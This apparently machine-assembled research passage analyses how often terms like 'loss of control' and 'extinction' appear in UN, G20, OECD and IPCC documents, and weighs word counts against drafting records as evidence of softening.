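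Speeches by the panel's leaders need their own category. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the Council on 23 September that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. The panel may not make such a call, because the General Assembly asked it for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Bengio was evidently speaking for himself, since the brief the panel had published two days earlier contained no recommendations. The UN's record of the meeting will still contain his speech, under a UN document number.

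Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had used stronger language earlier that month. AFPBB News' Japanese article *AIは「人類の存亡に関わる脅威」* (2026) reports that on 7 September he warned of a threat to humanity's survival, which an English-language story might well translate as "existential threat". His warning is a senior official's opinion, relevant to studies of what UN leaders say in public. Adding it to the eight hits in the July report would mix officials' language with experts', and the total would not describe either group.

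### The International AI Safety Report as a comparison

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is similar in most ways to the panel's work but comes from outside the UN. Its 2025 and 2026 editions both treat loss of control as a separate subject. Comparing the two bodies of work is therefore a useful way to check whether the UN setting makes experts more cautious.

e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a copy of a *Guardian* article, describes the report's 2025 edition as acknowledging fears of human extinction but noting that expert opinion varies. The UN panel wrote nearly the same thing in its September brief. Its longer, more general July report had left out the word "extinction", so whether the panel used the word probably depended more on the document's subject than on any UN taboo.

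The two share a chair and sources, however. The panel cites editions of the International AI Safety Report eight times in its July report, including in the sentence that introduces loss of control as a prominent risk. So a rise in both would be weaker evidence of a wider change than a rise in two independent series.

The comparison also suggests why experts might use these words more often now. When the 2025 edition came out, Bengio told the *Guardian* that AI agents could not yet plan far ahead, and that a system without that ability was "hardly going to be able to escape our control". By September 2026 he was saying that the conditions for loss of control had all been present in a real system. In the July report the panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Higher counts in later texts could therefore reflect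 new events and evidence, rather than a greater willingness among experts to use alarming words about the same facts.

### Length, mandate and the trend

The July report has eight core-term hits and the nine agreed texts have none. If the underlying rates were equal and the hits were independent, this split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but four of the hits come from one section, so they are plainly not independent. Counting documents gives a much weaker result. Only one of the ten documents contains a core term, and the chance that it would be the expert report is one in ten.

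Length explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The agreed texts average about 1,700 words, and the report is eleven times as long. If the report were cut into eleven pieces of that size, only four or five would contain a core term. At that rate, about three or four of the nine agreed texts would contain one, but none does.

Subject matter seems to account for much of the rest. The panel's section on AI agents has about 800 words and four hits for the core terms, a rate of 500 per 100,000. The remaining 18,200 words or so also have four hits, a rate of 22, barely above the upper limit of 19 for the agreed texts.

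The G7's Hiroshima code is the fairest agreed text to compare with that section, because it also deals with the dangers of advanced AI. It is three times as long but contains no core terms. This suggests that experts and governments differ in what they are willing to write, although the code dates from October 2023 and AI agents have become far more capable since. The panel's mandate also matters, because governments created the panel specifically to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

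There is too little evidence to say whether the terms have become more common in expert reports since 2019. Press accounts of the UN advisory body's final report do not settle the question. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) quotes the experts on markets and cooperation. The quoted passages contain no core term, but only a search of the full text would show whether the report uses any.

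The change is clearer within 2026. In July the panel used about one core term in every 2,400 words. In September it published a brief devoted to loss of control and used "extinction" for the first time. However, the two texts had different purposes, and a serious incident prompted the second. Adding a new panel that publishes regularly was also likely to raise the number of hits by itself. In 2024 the advisory body's report had recommended creating a scientific group of this kind, which helped bring the panel about.

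The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It will have the same authors and mandate as the July report, so it will be a better comparison than the brief or anything published earlier. A researcher should still calculate the rate with and without the pages on AI agents, because a longer section on that subject could raise the total by itself.

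## Inferring drafting choices from word frequencies

A count of zero in a final document does not show that anyone removed the term during drafting. The UN's scientific panel wrote "loss of control" in its July 2026 report, and the G20's ministers did not use the phrase in September. Concluding that somebody took it out means making a claim about what happened in a meeting, with only the final document as evidence. People make the same inference when a word appears in one year's communiqué and is missing from the next.

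Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows why the zero helps so little. To compare two explanations, A and B, for a missing word:

odds of A against B after the count = odds before the count × P(zero if A) / P(zero if B)

A word will be absent from the final text whether a government had it struck out or nobody ever proposed it. Since a count of zero has probability 1 under both explanations, it does not change the odds between them. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other.

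### Rival explanations

| Why the word is missing | What else a researcher should find |
|---|---|
| A government had it removed | An earlier draft with the word, and an objection in a record or a participant's account |
| Nobody proposed it | No draft with the word, and no delegation asking for it |
| The mandate excluded the subject | Terms of reference that leave the subject out |
| The host set another agenda | Several unrelated subjects missing in the same year, perhaps returning under the next host |
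| Drafters copied old wording | Long runs of words identical to an earlier text |
| The vocabulary changed | Other words for the same danger becoming more common |
| The text got shorter | Most subjects losing words in similar proportions |

Several of these can be true at once. A host with little interest in a subject may also want a short declaration, for example.

The American presidency of the G20 in 2026 illustrates how much a host can influence drafting. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) quotes two unnamed delegates on a drafting session in Washington at the end of June. They said the United States pressed the others to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the leaders' declaration, and to narrow the agenda to subjects such as immigration, terrorism and foreign investment. This is direct testimony about attempted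 removals, but both delegates evidently disliked the American position, and neither mentioned AI.

*US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said Washington would urge members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Even given these positions, the absence of core terms from the Chapel Hill statement doesn't show that the Americans deleted a Canadian warning. The American position concerned institutions, and Canada could have argued for safety throughout the meeting without using the word "catastrophic".

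A term's count can also be zero because drafters used other words for the same idea. The research terms were available to officials well before 2019. In their 2025 review, Jehn and colleagues found about ten academic documents on global catastrophic or existential risk from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Officials may have known the terms and avoided them. One of the policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed in 2019 and 2020 said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a phrase closer to what they already used. Another hoped that within three to five years people could mention such work to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". If many drafters thought like the first interviewee, a search for the core terms would miss text written by some of the people most worried about catastrophe.

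Core terms could well disappear from a declaration because it was shortened, without anyone deciding to remove them. If drafters used core terms at the rate of the UN panel's July report, 42 per 100,000 words, and each use were independent, a 10,000-word declaration would contain 4.2 on average and have a 1.5% chance of containing none. If the next host cut the declaration to 2,000 words, the average would fall to 0.84 and the chance of finding none would rise to 43%.

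### Evidence of a removal

Successive drafts can show that a word disappeared, but tracked amendments are more useful if they name the delegation that asked for each change. Leaked drafts can also help, but a researcher has to date them and check that they are the common negotiating text rather than one delegation's proposals.

Governments' explanations of vote and reservations in the UN record are more useful for studying words that stayed in a text than words that were deleted. A government that tried and failed to remove "catastrophic" has a reason to record its objection, while one that succeeded has little left to object to. However, governments that wanted to keep the word may mention its deletion.

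Interviews can reveal drafting choices that word counts cannot detect. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described helping an aide to a member of the US Congress change a small piece of wording in a directive, which led to a significant amount of money going to research on ethics relevant to catastrophic risk. According to the interviewee, the member neither understood nor cared about the subject. But the interviewee is the only source for this story and comes off well in it, so it would be good to have the aide's version.

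Even a complete set of drafts may not show a government's influence, because drafters anticipate objections. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, describe this practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Before each approval meeting, IPCC authors try to identify statements that governments will not accept, and sometimes censor themselves. If they drop a word at this stage, it never appears in the draft that governments receive, and the government that would have objected gets what it wanted without asking.

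### The climate precedent

The IPCC is probably the best case for comparing what word counts and drafting records can each contribute, because researchers have counted words in its reports and reporters have watched governments edit them.

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, extracted the text of six IPCC reports published between 2013 and 2019 and searched for every temperature in the form "X °C". They compared the mentions with a published estimate of how likely each level of warming would be at given concentrations of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but made up just over 10% of the mentions, and warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10% but made up less than 1%. More than half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C.

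This comparison has a benchmark, which a bare count lacks. If a level of warming is likely and harmful, it is reasonable to expect scientists to discuss it, whereas nobody knows how often a communiqué on AI ought to mention extinction. The benchmark is still open to dispute, because the team relied on one estimate of the probability of each level of warming, and scientists might have good reasons to write most about the temperatures that governments have adopted as targets.

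The search also picked up irrelevant mentions. When the team checked mentions of 5 °C to 10 °C, the share that referred to global warming ranged from none at 10 °C to 57% at 7 °C. One volume mentioned 8 °C three times, but one of those mentions concerned local warming in the Arctic and another the temperature that suits salmon. Because of these false hits, the raw figures understate how much the reports neglected high global temperatures. But a search for temperatures also misses passages that name only an emissions scenario, such as RCP8.5, which implies more than 4 °C of warming.

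Governments had no opportunity to remove higher temperatures line by line from most of the text of the IPCC reports. They accept the long underlying chapters without discussing each line, and reserve line-by-line discussion for the short Summary for Policymakers (IPCC, 2024). Jehn and colleagues searched the full reports, so line-by-line deletion can explain very little of the pattern. However, governments had influence earlier. At the Paris climate summit in 2015, they asked for a special report on 1.5 °C, which became one of the six reports. Removing it from the count reduced the mentions of 1.5 °C but left them well above what the probabilities would suggest.

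Jehn and colleagues suggest several other causes, including researchers responding to the Paris targets, the caution that consensus procedures encourage, and scientists' fear of being called alarmist. Their count is consistent with all of these explanations, and they call it "a useful starting point" rather than a definitive conclusion.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, is a far better source for the summaries. It is allowed to watch the approval meetings and names the countries that ask for each change. Its *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) covers the week in Interlaken, Switzerland, when delegates went through the summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment.

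One dispute was over a bracket naming carbon dioxide and methane as contributors to warming. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete it, while the United States wanted to keep it. New Zealand proposed a small change to show that carbon dioxide mattered more, which Togo and Niger thought would help countries with little money set priorities. Delegates eventually deleted the bracket and put the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote. A count of "methane" in the main text would show a deletion, while a count that included footnotes might show no loss. Neither count would show that readers who reached the footnote got more detail than before.

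Delegates made another deletion to avoid repetition. The draft gave observed warming as both 1.09 °C and, rounded, 1.1 °C. India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia thought one figure was enough, while the United States worried that dropping the familiar rounded one would confuse people. Delegates removed the rounded figure from the paragraph and kept the more precise one. Someone who saw only the two versions might wrongly suspect that governments were hiding the extent of warming.

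A Bloomberg story drawn from the same record and published in The Japan Times (2023) listed China, the United States and Saudi Arabia among countries that had significantly altered the summary. That fairly describes their influence, but in both of these disputes the Americans wanted to keep existing wording. Only the details of a dispute can show whether a country weakened the summary or just altered it.

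The Earth Negotiations Bulletin covers the plenary sessions but not the small informal meetings known as huddles, and delegates settled the dispute over methane in one of these. Many delegates, including many from developing countries, had gone home by Saturday night, before the summary was approved on Sunday. The IPCC treats a text as agreed when nobody asks to speak against it, according to De Pryck and Hulme, but some of those who didn't object to this summary had already left.

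A word that remains in the approved text may also have come close to being deleted. De Pryck and Hulme report that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from an earlier summary. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. A word count of the approved text can't distinguish the words in that paragraph from words that nobody questioned.

### The OECD Recommendation in 2019 and 2024

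No reporter publishes a comparable account of negotiations on AI, but the OECD Recommendation has a partial drafting record. In April 2024, nine days before ministers adopted the revised version, the OECD (2024) sent them a report on how the Recommendation was working and what to change. The report quotes four of the five original principles for trustworthy AI in full, so readers can compare them with the new ones.

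| In these four principles | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a safeguard for human rights | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks that systems should not pose | Unreasonable safety risks | Unreasonable safety or security risks |
| Stopping a system that behaves badly | Nothing | Ways to override, repair or decommission it |
| Traceability and risk management | Under safety | Moved to the fifth principle, on accountability |
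| Hits for core terms | 0 | 0 |
| Hits for near terms, exact forms | 0 | 0 |
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" in the safety principle | 3 | 2 |

Neither list of terms picks up the new provision for stopping a system. The count for "risk" in the safety principle falls from three to two because the OECD moved the paragraph on risk management elsewhere. A researcher relying on these figures would wrongly think that ministers had done nothing about control and had become slightly less concerned with risk.

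The report to ministers also contains a core term. In a paragraph on the safety principle, the OECD suggests an addition in light of discussions on the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it describes as a key topic at the Bletchley summit. The revised principle has two new paragraphs, one on the integrity of information and one on overriding and decommissioning AI systems. The OECD justifies the first separately, so the concern about losing control almost certainly prompted the second.

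The report shows that the people preparing the revision were concerned about more than faulty software. The Recommendation reflects this concern, which came from the Bletchley summit, but does not use the summit's vocabulary.

The change in wording could be read as softening. "Humans losing control" in April became "undue harm" and "undesired behaviour" in the text that ministers adopted in May. The OECD describes the change even more blandly, as "addressing safety concerns", in the background pages published with the current Recommendation.

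There are two good reasons to doubt that story. First, the phrase appears in the argument for a new clause, and drafters usually state what should happen rather than what prompted the clause. Second, the executive summary of the same April report describes the proposed change as mechanisms to deal with "potential harm or undesired behavior". This milder wording existed before the ministers met, so it is unlikely that they removed the stronger phrase at the last minute.

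Somebody might still have objected to a mention of losing control earlier. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, where member governments sit, proposed the draft revisions along with the report. If an early draft of the clause mentioned losing control and a later one did not, delegations' comments on those drafts could show who asked for the change. Without such comments, the simplest reading is that nobody tried to put the phrase into the Recommendation.

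Ministers did not adopt the April report's wording, so the match found there does not count toward the Recommendation's total. Readers can check the rest of the old text in copies outside the OECD's own page, including an April 2024 OECD file on a privacy-training website.

### Matching reused text

An ordinary comparison of the two versions would show the traceability paragraph as deleted from one principle and added to another. Text-reuse matching can show that the paragraph moved. It cuts each passage into overlapping runs of, say, five words, such as "AI actors should ensure traceability" and "actors should ensure traceability including". It then looks for runs that occur in both versions.

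A simple measure of copying is

*C* = runs found in both passages / all runs in the older passage

The 2019 traceability paragraph has 45 words and so 41 five-word runs. In the 2024 version, the OECD changed "outcomes" to "outputs" and "state of art" to "state of the art". Those two edits break six runs and leave 35, so *C* is 35/41, or 85%. The new clause on overriding and decommissioning shares no five-word run with the four quoted principles of 2019. A program that treated anything above 50% as copied would classify both passages correctly.

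If the run is only two or three words long, unrelated passages would match on phrases such as "of AI systems", and if it is fifteen, a single edit could hide most of a copied sentence. It is therefore sensible to try several lengths and read the borderline cases.

The researcher can then count the core terms in new wording separately. Suppose a 2,000-word revision contains no core terms, and drafters copied 1,500 of its words from a version that had none either. Only the 500 new words, a quarter of the text, provide evidence about current attitudes. At the July report's rate of 42 core terms per 100,000 words, those 500 words would contain 0.21 on average, and the chance of finding none would be 81%.

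Copying earlier language is still a choice, since governments that reopen a text could have added a catastrophic-risk term. They often have a practical reason not to, because changing one old sentence can lead other governments to seek changes too. Text matching cannot measure that reluctance. It also misses paraphrases, and when two documents share a passage, it does not show whether one was copied from the other or both from a third.

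### One event, several accounts

Governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN's scientific panel presented its report there. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries. Because so many participants published their views, readers can compare what participants wanted to discuss with what the chairs reported.

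UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence. Governments and others agreed that AI has great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; that countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills; that human rights, especially children's, need protection; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the core terms appears, although the panel had used them eight times in the report it presented.

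The Dialogue's agenda explains part of this. Organisers based the sessions on subjects listed by the General Assembly, including "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The co-chairs repeated that phrase verbatim in their first area of convergence. They also took "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights" from a session title. No session heading mentioned catastrophe, so anyone who wanted to discuss it had to do so under another subject.

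The agenda did include two headings close to the subject. One session was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the full title of the human rights session included "human oversight". Neither "human oversight" nor any form of "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy" appears in the four areas. This omission is more interesting than the missing core terms because these words were on the programme and presumably discussed. The co-chairs may have played safety down or heard no convergence on it.

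The statements from Geneva give some support to the second possibility. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a speech of about 1,200 words on behalf of all its members, said that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". It warned of "considerable societal risks", including harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial instability and lost income for artists. It praised the scientific panel and defended its independence. But it used none of the core terms and did not mention AI escaping human control. The EU has some of the world's strictest AI laws, and because it did not raise this risk in its main statement, the co-chairs had less reason to report agreement on it.

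The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) presents the joint recommendations of five civil society coalitions, which did not have to satisfy 163 delegations. The coalitions asked the co-chairs to adopt a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on several uses, including systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The four areas reflect neither request. But the coalitions' recommendations on AI policy contain no core terms either. They are mostly about rights, inequality, labour and the environment, and the demand on weapons concerns human misuse.

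Speeches can express alarm without using catastrophic-risk terms. In the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, a transcript of one session, Estonia's president compares AI with genetic engineering in the 1970s and 1980s, when scientists became frightened of what they might create. He says that only a few dozen people could use that technology then, whereas AI is in everybody's pocket, and people fear the speed of its development. A reader might classify this as a remark about losing control of a technology, or as part of the plea for better education that follows. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that Germany's digital minister also said AI might develop "faster than any of us realize", before turning to international cooperation.

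A researcher could use these transcripts to test properly whether the co-chairs' list was selective, by counting the delegations in every session that spoke of catastrophe or loss of control and comparing that number with how many raised subjects on the list. Leaving out loss of control would look selective if forty delegations had warned of it and only ten had mentioned children, but accurate if only two had warned of it.

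The search would need to be checked against the recordings, because the transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software and the United Nations says they are not official records. In the closing day's transcript, the software writes the name of one UN process as "WSIS", "WCIS" and "WISSAS", so it could easily garble a less familiar phrase. The UN has also cut 25 minutes from that day's recording since it was transcribed, so some passages may now be impossible to check.

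Even a large gap between the speeches and the summary would not prove that anyone softened the summary, because softening means weakening a stronger earlier version. The panel's report was not a draft of the co-chairs' summary. The panel assessed evidence, while the co-chairs reported where participants seemed to agree, and a danger can be serious without being a point of agreement. In the consultations beforehand, governments had put AI capacity ahead of safety. We would need the co-chairs' earlier drafts, or an account from someone who worked on them, to show that the summary was softened.

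### The case for counting

Counting is still useful because it takes little effort and is repeatable. An interview programme like Nathan and Hyams's takes months and depends on who agrees to talk, and other researchers cannot replicate an anonymous delegate's recollection.

Counts also help readers find the pages that deserve a careful reading. The passage on humans losing control is one paragraph in an OECD report of nearly forty pages, most of them about national strategies, privacy and transparency. A reader who starts with the executive summary might never reach it, but a search for "losing control" finds it immediately. The search doesn't show why the phrase is there.

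A word count can disprove some claims about drafting, and ruling out a removal is much easier than proving one. For example, a claim that the OECD dropped "extinction" from its safety principle in 2024 would be false, because the word does not appear in the principle's 2019 wording.

Word counts would be most informative for comparing drafts, but researchers have rarely been able to obtain drafts of AI texts. Two successive drafts of a resolution have the same mandate and sponsor and nearly the same length, and drafters usually copy most of the later one from the earlier. If "catastrophic" occurs once in the first draft and not in the second, these similarities rule out most other explanations, so a difference of one occurrence can be better evidence of a drafting choice than a trend across eight years of final texts.
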